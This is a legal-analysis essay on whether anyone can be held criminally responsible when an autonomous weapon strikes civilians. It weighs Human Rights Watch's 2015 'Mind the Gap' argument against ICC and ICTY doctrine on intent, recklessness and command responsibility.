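# The accountability gap for autonomous weapons: foreseeability and criminal intent in war-crimes law

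## The 2015 argument and the law it relies on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It can kill people whom the law of war protects, but war-crimes law generally punishes only people who acted with a guilty mind, and when a machine has picked the target there may be no such person. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, meaning that an unlawful killing has occurred but no one meets the legal conditions for responsibility. Philosophers raised the problem first. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of their debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Andreas Matthias wrote of a "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the term to weapons in 2007.

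Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the best-known legal version of the argument, *Mind the Gap*, in 2015. *Mind the Gap* concludes that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability, and that states should therefore ban autonomous weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments and scholars have never agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. In *Introduction*, the 2024 essay that opens a journal issue on war crimes and autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo found no accepted definition in any international legal instrument and cited a count of at least 12 competing ones. The closest thing to an agreed text came on 4 September 2026 from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty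 that restricts particular kinds of arms. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the group's working description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and with loss of life as the result.

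The word "capable" is important in this description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair told delegates shortly before the adoption that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The Chair added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if soldiers give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects within that class to engage. The Chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that the soldiers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

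*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which human operators define a target profile in advance and the system compares its sensor data against that profile. Most of the legal difficulty arises because the operator intends to attack a category, such as enemy tanks in a certain valley, while the system strikes a particular object there, which the operator may never have seen.

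The accountability gap does not arise in the same way with a remotely operated drone, whose pilot chooses the target and fires, or with decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person who then decides whether to attack. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that an earlier GGE draft would not cover such software, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Gaeta and Bo point out that recommendations raise their own problem of responsibility, since people tend to defer to them, but a court can still examine the human decision to attack. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the 2026 wording may cover sensors and analytical software in a military network merely because they could feed information to an autonomous weapon.

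Human Rights Watch used a different definition in 2015. It defined a "fully autonomous weapon" as one that selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control", and it excluded any system whose operator could review and veto each strike. No weapon yet met that definition. Human Rights Watch treated Phalanx, an American naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, as a precursor. Phalanx, in service since 1980, may well already meet the GGE's capability test, because systems of this kind can also engage military aircraft. More recent weapons are closer to the Human Rights Watch definition. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, mentions the allegation that the Kargu-2, a drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, was used in Libya in 2020.

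### The guilty mind

A crime has two parts. The *actus reus* is the conduct, plus its result if the crime's definition includes one. The *mens rea* is the mental state required for guilt. Directing an attack at civilians, killing a soldier who is surrendering and launching an attack that causes disproportionate civilian harm are all conduct that can amount to a war crime. Human Rights Watch uses "criminal act" for the conduct alone, which can mislead readers because a robot may commit a "criminal act" in this sense even though no crime has taken place.

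Criminal lawyers rank mental states by how closely the person's mind was bound up with the harm.

| Mental state | The person's attitude to the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Aims to bring it about | A man shoots a rival in order to kill him. |
| Virtual certainty | Knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, without aiming at it | A man blows up a cargo plane in flight for the insurance money, knowing that the crew will die. |
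| Dolus eventualis | Foresees it as possible and accepts it | An arsonist realises that someone may be asleep in the warehouse, and is content to let them burn if so. |
| Recklessness | Consciously takes an unjustified risk of it | A driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming and hoping that none is. |
| Negligence | Fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A hunter fires at a rustling bush beside a footpath, and it never occurs to him that a walker might be there. |

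Dolus eventualis, from continental European law, is similar to recklessness, from English and American law, but the two differ in the person's attitude toward the harm. An arsonist who has accepted that someone may die acts with dolus eventualis, whereas a driver who knowingly risks killing someone but would be horrified by a death is reckless.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets its general standard near the top of this scale. As law professor Rebecca Crootof quotes it in her 2016 article *War Torts*, the treaty extends intent to a person who is aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Because the treaty says "will", a person who thinks only that civilians *might* die does not obviously meet the standard. Rulings of the ICC and of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia differ on whether anything less can be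 enough.

A danger is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the accused's position, with the information at hand, would have seen it. *Foresight* means that the accused actually did see it. The hunter in the table lacked foresight, although the danger was foreseeable. Negligence requires only foreseeability, while each of the four mental states above it requires foresight, at least of a possibility. An operator who never considered that a weapon might misidentify a vehicle therefore cannot be reckless, however obvious that possibility was to everyone else. If nobody could have predicted the error, the operator was not even negligent.

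### "Mind the Gap"

The 38-page report came out just before a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which the CCW's member states held in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. Its lead author was Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in the arms division of Human Rights Watch who also taught at the Harvard clinic (Human Rights Watch, 2015). She addressed the experts on 16 April (Harvard Law School, 2015). Human Rights Watch was then the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that sought a pre-emptive ban. The report is a legal analysis that campaigners wrote in support of a position they already held.

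Human Rights Watch's 2015 argument concerns the personal accountability of human beings or companies. Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, and that doing so might change the state's conduct. It concentrates on individuals for two reasons. First, the Fourth Geneva Convention and its first Additional Protocol already oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. Second, it appeals to the purposes of punishment, quoting the Nuremberg Tribunal's holding that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

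The argument runs in five steps.

1. **A machine cannot be guilty.** It has no intentions and so no mens rea, international criminal courts generally try only natural persons, and a machine would not experience a punishment as one. This is a legal premise that rests on a factual claim about what machines are like.
2. **The people around the machine usually lack intent, knowledge or control.** A court could convict someone who deployed the weapon in order to commit a crime. In the more common case, Human Rights Watch argues, the operator would not have foreseen the unlawful strike, and a commander would lack the knowledge or control that liability for subordinates requires. The standards are legal; the claim that people will usually fall short of them is factual.
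3. **Civil law does not fill the hole.** Immunities protect armed forces and their contractors from most lawsuits, and victims would struggle to prove that a product was defective. This premise is legal, and Human Rights Watch draws it mainly from the law of the United States.
4. **Deterrence and retribution therefore fail.** The half about deterrence is factual, because it concerns how people respond to the threat of punishment. The half about retribution is moral: victims deserve to see a guilty party condemned, and compensation is no substitute.
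5. **States should therefore prohibit the weapons.** Human Rights Watch recommends a binding treaty, along with national laws, against their development, production and use. This is a moral and political conclusion.

Governments have offered little resistance to the first premise. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, delegations at the GGE appear to agree that legal responsibility will lie with a human. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft, included a statement that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This principle excludes the machine as a defendant, but a prosecutor would still have to find a particular person with the required state of mind.

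The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is worded in two ways. At the launch, Human Rights Watch spoke of operators who "could not foresee" an unlawful attack, which is a claim about foreseeability. The full text also contains the weaker claim that an operator is unlikely to have foreseen civilian casualties, which concerns what the operator actually foresaw. A law that punished negligence would cover an operator who failed to think of a foreseeable danger, but no rule based on fault would apply if the danger was unforeseeable. Gaeta and Bo note that self-learning systems could interact with their surroundings in ways that neither developer nor user can foresee.

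A third possibility lies between these and may be the most realistic. In its discussion of product liability, Human Rights Watch describes the hazards of such weapons as "generally apparent but unpredictable in specifics". A commander might know that a certain model sometimes mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, but not when or where it will next do so. The kind of error is then foreseeable but the particular strike is not, so it is misleading to call the harm unforeseeable without specifying which is meant. The hardest legal question in the dispute is how much liability can rest on such general knowledge. Human Rights Watch had no cases from which to answer it in 2015, so its claim about what would "usually" happen was a prediction.

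The fourth premise is less secure than it looks. Human Rights Watch bases its claim about deterrence on the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who writes that rational people weigh what they expect to lose by an offence against what they expect to gain, and that offences fall as punishment becomes more certain. But the threat of punishment cannot deter people from causing a specific harm they have no way to anticipate. At most it could make commanders slower to deploy the weapon at all, and pressure on the state might achieve that too. Retribution does not depend on changing behaviour. Docherty objects that calling these deaths an "accident" or a "glitch" would trivialise them, and that objection, if it is right, applies even where punishment would deter nobody.

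The fourth step could lead to answers other than the fifth, such as new rules of liability or limits on where armies may use the weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would provide only compensation. It also argues that limits tend to fail in war, and cites cluster munitions as evidence. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. The analogy has some force, but it relies on only one type of weapon.

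Human Rights Watch presents the accountability gap as one of several concerns, along with doubts that a machine could tell civilians from fighters, the danger of an arms race and the affront to human dignity when a machine takes a life. Closing the gap would therefore not defeat the case for a ban, and someone who accepts that the gap exists may still prefer regulation. Human Rights Watch was still calling for binding law in 2026, when it urged states in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) to open treaty negotiations that November. The states failed to do so, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

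### The tank and the bus

An example from Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, makes the rival positions easier to compare. It appears in both the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* and Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Soldiers program an autonomous weapon to attack tanks, but after launch it strikes a bus full of civilians. The operator does not intend to hit civilians, but does not suspend the attack.

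These facts do not establish the operator's state of mind, and Opinio Juris describes two possibilities. In the first, the operator did not perceive the risk that the weapon would hit a civilian object. This is negligence if a reasonable operator would have perceived the risk; otherwise, the operator is not at fault. In the second, the operator foresaw the risk and went ahead, which is recklessness or, if the operator had accepted the deaths, dolus eventualis. Neither possibility involves direct intent or virtual certainty. Crootof's *War Torts* gives a similar example at sea, in which a weapon set to torpedo enemy warships within a fixed area sinks a cruise ship.

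Scholars disagree even about whether the strike on the bus would be unlawful. Abhimanyu Jain, a contributor to the journal issue that Gaeta and Bo edited, argues that an attacker who hits civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake has not violated the prohibition on attacking them. If he is right, and the operator in the first version made such a mistake, there would be no accountability gap, because there would be no unlawful act for anyone to answer for. Gaeta and Bo reject this reading because the prohibition expressly lists its exceptions and mistake is not among them.

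## Those who launch or program the weapon

If the strike on the bus was unlawful, as Gaeta and Bo maintain, the obvious person to prosecute is the operator who launched the weapon. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that a court could hold the operator directly responsible only if he had deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as wilfully killing civilians. On this account, the operator decided to deploy the weapon but did not order the strike on the bus, so his guilt depends on what he intended when he deployed it.

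No court has ruled on the war-crimes liability of those who launch or program an autonomous weapon. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no war-crimes prosecution over an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about snipers, artillery and militias.

### Whose act is the strike?

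A court would first have to find that the operator performed the criminal act, although the weapon selected the bus. A few theorists treat any movement of a machine as the machine's own act, even when a human steers it by remote control. On the traditional view, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, so a machine cannot perform one.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, concludes that the strike is always the act of the weapon's user. She separates the act from the circumstances that make it criminal. The act is directing or launching an attack, which the user does by employing the weapon. The presence of civilians where the weapon strikes is a circumstance, and the *actus reus* is the same even if a system failure brought that circumstance about. Lawyers already reason this way about conventional weapons. If a missile veers off course and hits a house, nobody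 doubts that the crew who fired it carried out an attack.

Gaeta argues that an operator whose autonomous weapon hits a bus has "directed an attack" even if the operator meant it to hit only tanks. The Elements of Crimes, the document that spells out each offence for the ICC, lists "directed an attack" and the civilian object of the attack as separate elements, which would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". The comparison with a stray missile is still imperfect, because a missile crew chooses a particular target, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may choose only a category. But that difference concerns what the operator knew, which belongs to *mens rea*.

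### Intent at the International Criminal Court

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. Knowing of a circumstance, such as the civilian status of the people in a vehicle, means being aware that it exists. Human Rights Watch's formula is slightly too narrow because virtual certainty about a consequence can count as intent.

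The court's judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 includes dolus eventualis. In January 2007, the judges who confirmed the charges against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that it does. Badar, in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, records that the same chamber declined to rely on the concept in September 2008, in the case of another militia leader, Germain Katanga. In June 2009, a different chamber rejected it outright in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, holding that the accused must have been virtually certain of a consequence and that foreseeing it as possible, or even probable, is not enough. The 2012 trial judgment against Lubanga followed this strict reading. Katanga's trial judges wrote in 2014 that the accused must find it nearly impossible to imagine that the consequence will not occur. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the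 Commission of International Crimes*, describes the strict reading as the leading view in the court's practice, although some scholars still defend the broader one.

Greipl also sees a difficulty with deliberate crimes, which Human Rights Watch treats as the easy case. She imagines a soldier who sends a machine-learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy. Under most national laws, a person who tries to cause a death intends it even if he thinks he will probably fail, and most scholars read Article 30 the same way. A minority take the words "intent *and* knowledge" literally, so that the soldier must also know that the weapon will kill. The less predictable the weapon is, the harder that would be to prove.

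Two war crimes in the Rome Statute are relevant to the bus. One of them, Article 8(2)(b)(i), punishes anyone who intentionally directs attacks against civilians, whether or not anybody dies. The Elements of Crimes require that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, concludes that an operator who fails to notice the machine's error will usually not know that the victims are civilians, and so cannot intend to attack them. An honest mistake rules out intent even if it is unreasonable, although judges may treat an absurd belief as a sign that the accused is lying.

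Scholars even dispute whether virtual certainty is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Coco cites Héctor Olásolo, who thinks it is, and Kai Ambos, who requires that the attack be aimed at harming civilians. If Ambos is right, an operator who knew for certain that the weapon would also destroy a bus, and regretted it, would not be guilty of this crime.

In practice the court has been more flexible. In the Katanga case, and again in Bosco Ntaganda's in 2019, judges treated the indiscriminate way fighters carried out an attack as evidence that they intended to hit civilians. Coco adds that the accused must at least have known that civilians were there. An operator who released a tank-hunting weapon over a crowded road would therefore be more likely to be convicted than one who released it over a remote valley. Gaeta doubts the statute allows the court to go this far, since it contains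 no separate crime of indiscriminate attack.

The other offence, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, covers attacks on lawful targets. It punishes a person who launches an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Knowing that it might cause such harm is not enough. According to Coco, a footnote in the Elements of Crimes also requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive, and an operator who never thought about the bus made no such judgement. The statute includes this crime only for international armed conflicts, not civil wars. It is also unclear whether the deaths on the bus are incidental. They are if the "attack" is the whole mission against the tanks, but not if each engagement is a separate attack, because the bus was then the target of one.

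### The lower threshold in *Galić*

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted a less demanding mental state. According to the ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić*, its 2003 summary of the verdict, prosecutors accused General Galić of a sniping and shelling campaign against the civilians of Sarajevo between 1992 and 1994. The judges had to interpret "wilfully", which the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also uses to describe the crime of making civilians the object of attack. They held that it includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. The ICTY's Appeals Chamber confirmed this in the later Pavle Strugar case, stating that the violence must be directed against civilians "either deliberately against them or through recklessness", in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network.

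An operator who realised the weapon might hit a bus and launched it anyway could be guilty under this standard, but would probably go free at the ICC. An operator who never thought of the danger would not be convicted under either standard.

The tribunal's threshold is not entirely clear. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which contains the same broad definition, describes recklessness as *accepting* the possibility of a result. That is closer to dolus eventualis and might not cover an operator who hoped the weapon would identify targets correctly. But Gaeta quotes a passage in *Galić* suggesting that it is enough if the attacker "should have been aware" of the victim's civilian status, which sounds more like negligence.

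The Protocol's crime is also harder to prove in one respect, because a prosecutor must show that the attack caused death or serious injury, whereas the ICC's crime of attacking civilians requires no casualties.

The tribunal closed in 2017 and its judgments do not bind the ICC, but national courts can still follow them. Gaeta gives the example of the Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which took a similar approach in its 2009 verdict against Novak Đukić. The size of the accountability gap therefore depends partly on which court hears the case. Human Rights Watch's claim about direct responsibility is close to accurate for the ICC but too sweeping for war-crimes law in general.

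### Error rates and knowledge

A commander who has seen test results may know how often a weapon makes mistakes, but that knowledge settles little. Suppose that the weapon in the bus example mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank in one engagement out of 1,000, that it carries out 20 engagements per mission, and that each engagement is independent of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in a mission is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over 200 missions, or 4,000 engagements, that chance rises to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%.

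| Invented error rate per engagement | Chance of at least one wrongful strike in one mission | Chance over 200 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2% | About 98% |
| 1 in 20 | About 64% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 5 | About 99% | Practically 100% |

If the weapon is wrong 1 time in 20, an operator should expect an average of one wrongful strike per mission, but the chance of at least one on any given mission is 64%. The judges in *Bemba* held that foreseeing a probability of this kind is not enough. The chance reaches 99% only if the weapon is wrong about 1 time in 5, and an operator who knowingly used such a weapon would struggle to persuade a court that he was attacking only tanks. Recklessness covers a much wider range of error rates. An operator who knew of the 1-in-20 rate and launched the weapon near a busy road would be an obvious candidate. At 1 in 1,000, the prosecutor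 would have to show that a 2% risk of a wrongful strike was unjustified, which depends on how much the tanks mattered and what else the army could have used against them.

The commander who authorises all 200 missions, unlike an operator who launches one, can be almost sure that the weapon will hit a civilian vehicle at some point. In ordinary language he knows that it will happen, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute refers to consequences that will occur in the ordinary course of events. But the Statute attaches guilt to a particular attack. The crime of disproportionate attack requires knowledge that "such attack" will cause the harm, and the chance for any one mission is only 2%. If near-certainty across a whole campaign were enough, almost any commander of a long air war would know in the same sense that some bombs would kill civilians unlawfully, however careful the crews were. A court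 would therefore probably not accept the 98% chance across the campaign as knowledge about the strike on the bus. A prosecutor could try to treat the campaign as a single attack, since Gaeta thinks that "directing" an attack may cover every stage of the decision to attack. The commander's position would also get worse over time if he read reports of three destroyed buses and changed nothing, because he could then hardly deny that he had foreseen a fourth.

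Errors by real weapons would be less evenly spread than in the example. Gaeta cites a warning by Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. Errors would then come in clusters. If the weapon confused buses with tanks only at dusk, most missions might contain no errors and a few might contain many. Even with the same average error rate, the 98% figure would then be too high, but a commander who had learnt of the flaw would be much closer to certain that errors would occur on a mission at dusk. Bo adds that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, and that states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable.

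### What the operator perceives

As a partial remedy, Bo argued in her 2021 article *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* that courts should read the crime of attacking civilians as including dolus eventualis and recklessness. In her view, a person who knowingly accepts that an AI-powered attack may kill civilians acts criminally, but a strict reading of intent does not cover that conduct. She also found that most cases of human-machine teaming would not meet even these lower standards, because the operator must perceive the risk, and working with a machine changes what the operator perceives.

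One reason is automation bias, which Coco defines as the tendency to trust a machine's information too much, even when other sources contradict it. A related problem is complacency, in which people watch a machine less carefully because they assume it is working. In studies, pilots with an automated aid did better than those without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it. Some trusted an engine-fire warning system even after the researchers had told them it could fail.

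Coco's military example comes from the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified an approaching aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide. They could overrule the system but had not been properly trained, and they accepted the classification and shot down a British military aircraft, killing both crew members. Because the dead were allied soldiers, the case did not raise the crime of attacking civilians, so Coco asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. Operators who sincerely believed they were firing at a missile would have lacked intent. If the possibility of error never crossed their minds, they would not have been reckless either, though they might still have been negligent.

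The studies that Coco reviews found that people trust a machine more the longer it has worked well and the less it leaves them to do. A more reliable weapon would make fewer errors, but its operators would be less likely to foresee the ones that remained.

This does not excuse everyone who relies on a machine. Bo (2025) quotes a report by *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, Israeli decision-support software that recommended people as targets but was not an autonomous weapon. One source told the magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the account is accurate, the approving officer may have sincerely trusted the machine. But an officer who knows that the check is a formality and that the machine makes mistakes may be consciously taking a risk. A court would have to determine which was true of the particular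 officer.

Bo's 2021 conclusion should also be applied with care to fully autonomous weapons, because her article dealt with semi-autonomous weapons and AI support for targeting decisions. An officer who approves targets on a screen has seconds to notice an error, while a commander who plans to launch an autonomous weapon may have days to study its test results. The commander will know less about any particular strike but has more time to consider the general risk, and under the *Galić* standard that could be enough to convict him.

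### Programmers

Programmers influence how an autonomous weapon will choose its targets long before anyone launches it. Bo argues that this gives them a kind of control that continues after soldiers take over the weapon, so programmers could be responsible for war crimes if they were able to understand and foresee the risk. Gaeta disagrees, because a war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be linked to it, and programmers usually work in peacetime on weapons not meant for any particular war. Her objection is weaker for a programmer who retrains the software during a war, using data from the front, so that soldiers can use it the following week.

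Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta also raises the possibility that, if this duty bound the individuals who develop or acquire the weapon, they might be criminally liable for a serious failure to carry out the review. She presents this as a hypothesis that still needs to be explored.

The distance between the programmer's work and the strike also complicates causation. Years may pass between them, and commanders and operators make their own decisions in the meantime. Bo expects courts to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, but she warns that this may be impossible to establish with some opaque AI methods. Many people will also have contributed to the system, including those who labelled the training data and those who tested it. Human Rights Watch predicted that programmers and operators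 would blame each other, which could obstruct a prosecution even where a user had deployed the weapon to commit a crime. A prosecutor also cannot establish a guilty mind by combining what several people knew separately. If one engineer knew that the software confused large vehicles with one another, and another knew that the army would use it near a bus route, neither foresaw a strike on a bus.

A prosecutor might instead charge a programmer with aiding and abetting. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that they know their help would assist the crime. Under either rule, the programmer must generally have assisted an actual crime, and the operator in the bus example did not commit one if he had no guilty mind.

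The outcome is different if the programmer is a saboteur who writes the software to treat buses as tanks. Human Rights Watch accepts that someone who designs a weapon with the specific intent to kill civilians would probably be criminally liable. The operator's innocence would not protect the saboteur, because Article 25 also applies to a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty.

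A programmer who discovers that the software sometimes confuses buses with tanks, and says nothing to protect a contract, is at least reckless, even though he does not want anyone to die. The ICC would probably acquit him unless he knew the defect was virtually certain to cause a wrongful strike in the conditions soldiers would face. A court that followed *Galić* might accept recklessness as sufficient, but the prosecutor would still have to prove causation and a link to the conflict. His silence also makes it harder to convict the operator, who might have foreseen the danger if he had known about the defect.

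Under American civil law, according to Human Rights Watch, a contractor who deliberately hides a known danger from the government loses the immunity that normally covers weapons built to government specifications. A separate immunity for wartime activities would probably still defeat a lawsuit over the bus.

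## Those who fail to prevent or stop the attack

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, even if he took no part in them. War-crimes tribunals developed the doctrine after the Second World War, and prosecutors have often used it when they could not prove that a leader took part directly. It looks promising for autonomous weapons because it does not require that the commander intended the crime, but Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that commanders would escape liability in most cases.

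### The elements of command responsibility

A prosecutor has to prove four things.

- The commander had effective control over the subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Formal rank is not enough, and a militia leader without any rank can have such control.
- The subordinate committed a crime or was about to commit one.
- The commander knew this, or had constructive knowledge of it, which means that the available information should have alerted him.
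- He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crime or to have it punished.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also requires that the crime result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. ICC judges disagreed about what this means in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whom the court convicted as a commander in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018. Some thought a high probability that he could have averted the crimes was enough, while two appeal judges thought no causal link was needed.

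The courts also differ on constructive knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the commander "had reason to know", meaning that he had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, such as reports of earlier crimes by the same men. If he had received no warning, he was not liable for failing to look for one. Under Article 28, the test is whether a military commander "should have known". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 took this to mean that a commander must find out what his troops are doing, even if nothing has alerted him. On that reading, negligence is enough. The trial judges did not deal with the point, so the reading rests on a preliminary decision.

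Human Rights Watch applied the tribunal's test, which it regarded as customary law, and mentioned only in a note that treaties word the rule differently. The choice of test can change the result if, for example, a manufacturer's trials show that a weapon confuses buses with tanks, but the commander never asks to see the results. Under the tribunal's test, he lacks constructive knowledge because he has had no warning, whereas under Article 28 a court could find that he should have asked. The ICC's test of guilt is thus easier to meet than the tribunal's for commanders, although it is harder to meet for operators.

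### Whether a weapon can commit a crime

The most serious of Human Rights Watch's four obstacles is that there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. The organization compares the weapon to a subordinate soldier and notes that a commander is liable only if the subordinate has committed a complete offence, including its mental element. A machine cannot commit a complete offence because it has no mind.

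Buchan and Tsagourias accept the comparison but reject the conclusion. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, such as malware that selects its own targets inside a network, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a drone that hunts tanks. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates because a system of command limits those decisions, and Buchan and Tsagourias think the same is true of the weapon. They also argue that "crime" in Article 28 means the prohibited act, whether or not the perpetrator was culpable. A commander must step in when a crime is only about to happen, before anyone could establish guilt, and he need not know which of his men is responsible. If a mentally impaired soldier killed civilians, the commander who let it happen would still be liable.

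Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, answers that the impaired soldier is an exception, excused because of an unusual condition, whereas no machine can ever form the required intent. She finds no convincing reason to drop the rule that the subordinate must have satisfied every element of the crime.

Spadaro has the better argument under existing law. Intent separates the war crime of attacking civilians from a mistake. If the act alone were enough, a commander could be guilty of failing to prevent an accident. Buchan and Tsagourias also combine the most useful parts of two bodies of law. They take the "should have known" test from the Rome Statute but follow the Yugoslavia tribunal in treating the commander's offence as a breach of his own duty. Article 28 of the Statute instead makes him responsible for the crimes of his forces, and according to Spadaro, most judges and scholars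 read the doctrine that way.

She overstates one objection, however, when she warns that anyone in apparent control would always be liable if the law no longer required a guilty subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require effective control, constructive knowledge and a failure to take reasonable measures, so a careful commander would have a defence.

### What one error reveals about identical weapons

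Human Rights Watch also doubts that commanders would know enough. A commander would have actual knowledge of a coming strike only if the weapon reported its target before firing. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that even then, the report might be unintelligible or arrive a fraction of a second before the strike. Most cases would therefore depend on constructive knowledge.

Human Rights Watch asks, without answering, whether an unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make, model or programming. The nearest precedents concern human subordinates. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that past offences by a particular group of subordinates may be alarming enough to require an inquiry.

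That reasoning should apply more readily to software than to soldiers. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, that tells his commander little about soldiers in another battalion. But identical weapons, as Scharre warned, are likely to share a software flaw, so a commander who hears that another unit's weapon has hit a bus has been warned about his own. The warning would be weaker if the fault lay in one machine, such as a damaged sensor, or if the weapons kept learning after deployment and no longer behaved alike. But a commander who has heard of the error and doesn't know its cause has good reason to ask what it was.

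The information also has to reach the commander. If another brigade hit a bus and never circulated its report, the tribunal's test would probably protect him. Under Article 28, a court could ask why he had no arrangement for receiving such reports. Buchan and Tsagourias would also count errors in training exercises, technical reports and press coverage of a defect. They would not accept a commander's plea that he did not understand the technology.

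Human Rights Watch also asks whether a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter gives notice that it may misjudge proportionality. This inference is weaker, because recognising a target and estimating the harm around it are different tasks, and a weapon may do only one of them well.

These doubts lead Human Rights Watch to predict an "accountability-free period". A court can convict a human soldier of a crime even if his commander had no warning. Human Rights Watch argues that if a machine carries out the same act, nobody is responsible until a warning arrives, and the machine may repeat the act in the meantime. Shared software could make this worse, since a whole fleet might make the same error on the same day, before anyone reported it.

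The period could be much shorter than this suggests. Under Article 28, a commander who ignored available test results might have constructive knowledge before the first launch. Buchan and Tsagourias add that a reasonable commander would not deploy an untested weapon, or one whose behaviour he could not reliably predict. The claim is strongest for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. SIPRI (2022) notes that it is still unclear which accidents would count as unforeseeable.

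### Punishing and controlling a machine

Human Rights Watch argues that half of the commander's duty to "prevent or punish" does not apply to autonomous weapons, because nobody can punish a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the Rome Statute refers to a duty to "repress" crimes, which the trial judges in *Bemba* defined with words such as "restrain" and "keep or hold back". A commander can restrain a weapon by having its software repaired or withdrawing it from the field.

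Spadaro goes further than Human Rights Watch. She argues that the doctrine cannot apply because a commander could never discipline a weapon or hand it over to prosecutors, and so lacks effective control over it. But the definition of effective control she quotes from *Bemba* refers to the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* submit them to the authorities, so a commander who can prevent the strike seems to satisfy it. The impossibility of punishment is the weakest of the four obstacles, and Human Rights Watch accepts that a duty to prevent would remain.

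A commander's ability to prevent the strike depends on how much control he has over the weapon. Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon may act too fast for a human to interrupt it, or may lose its data link. Designers may even want it to keep operating when communications fail. Buchan and Tsagourias agree that control varies with the design. A commander who can watch a weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort its mission has effective control. He may have no control over a weapon like Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The facility's network was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not communicate with Stuxnet once it was inside.

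Current practice is closer to the supervised weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that often operate under human supervision, generally in places without civilians. It also warns of a trend towards looser limits on where armies use them and against which targets.

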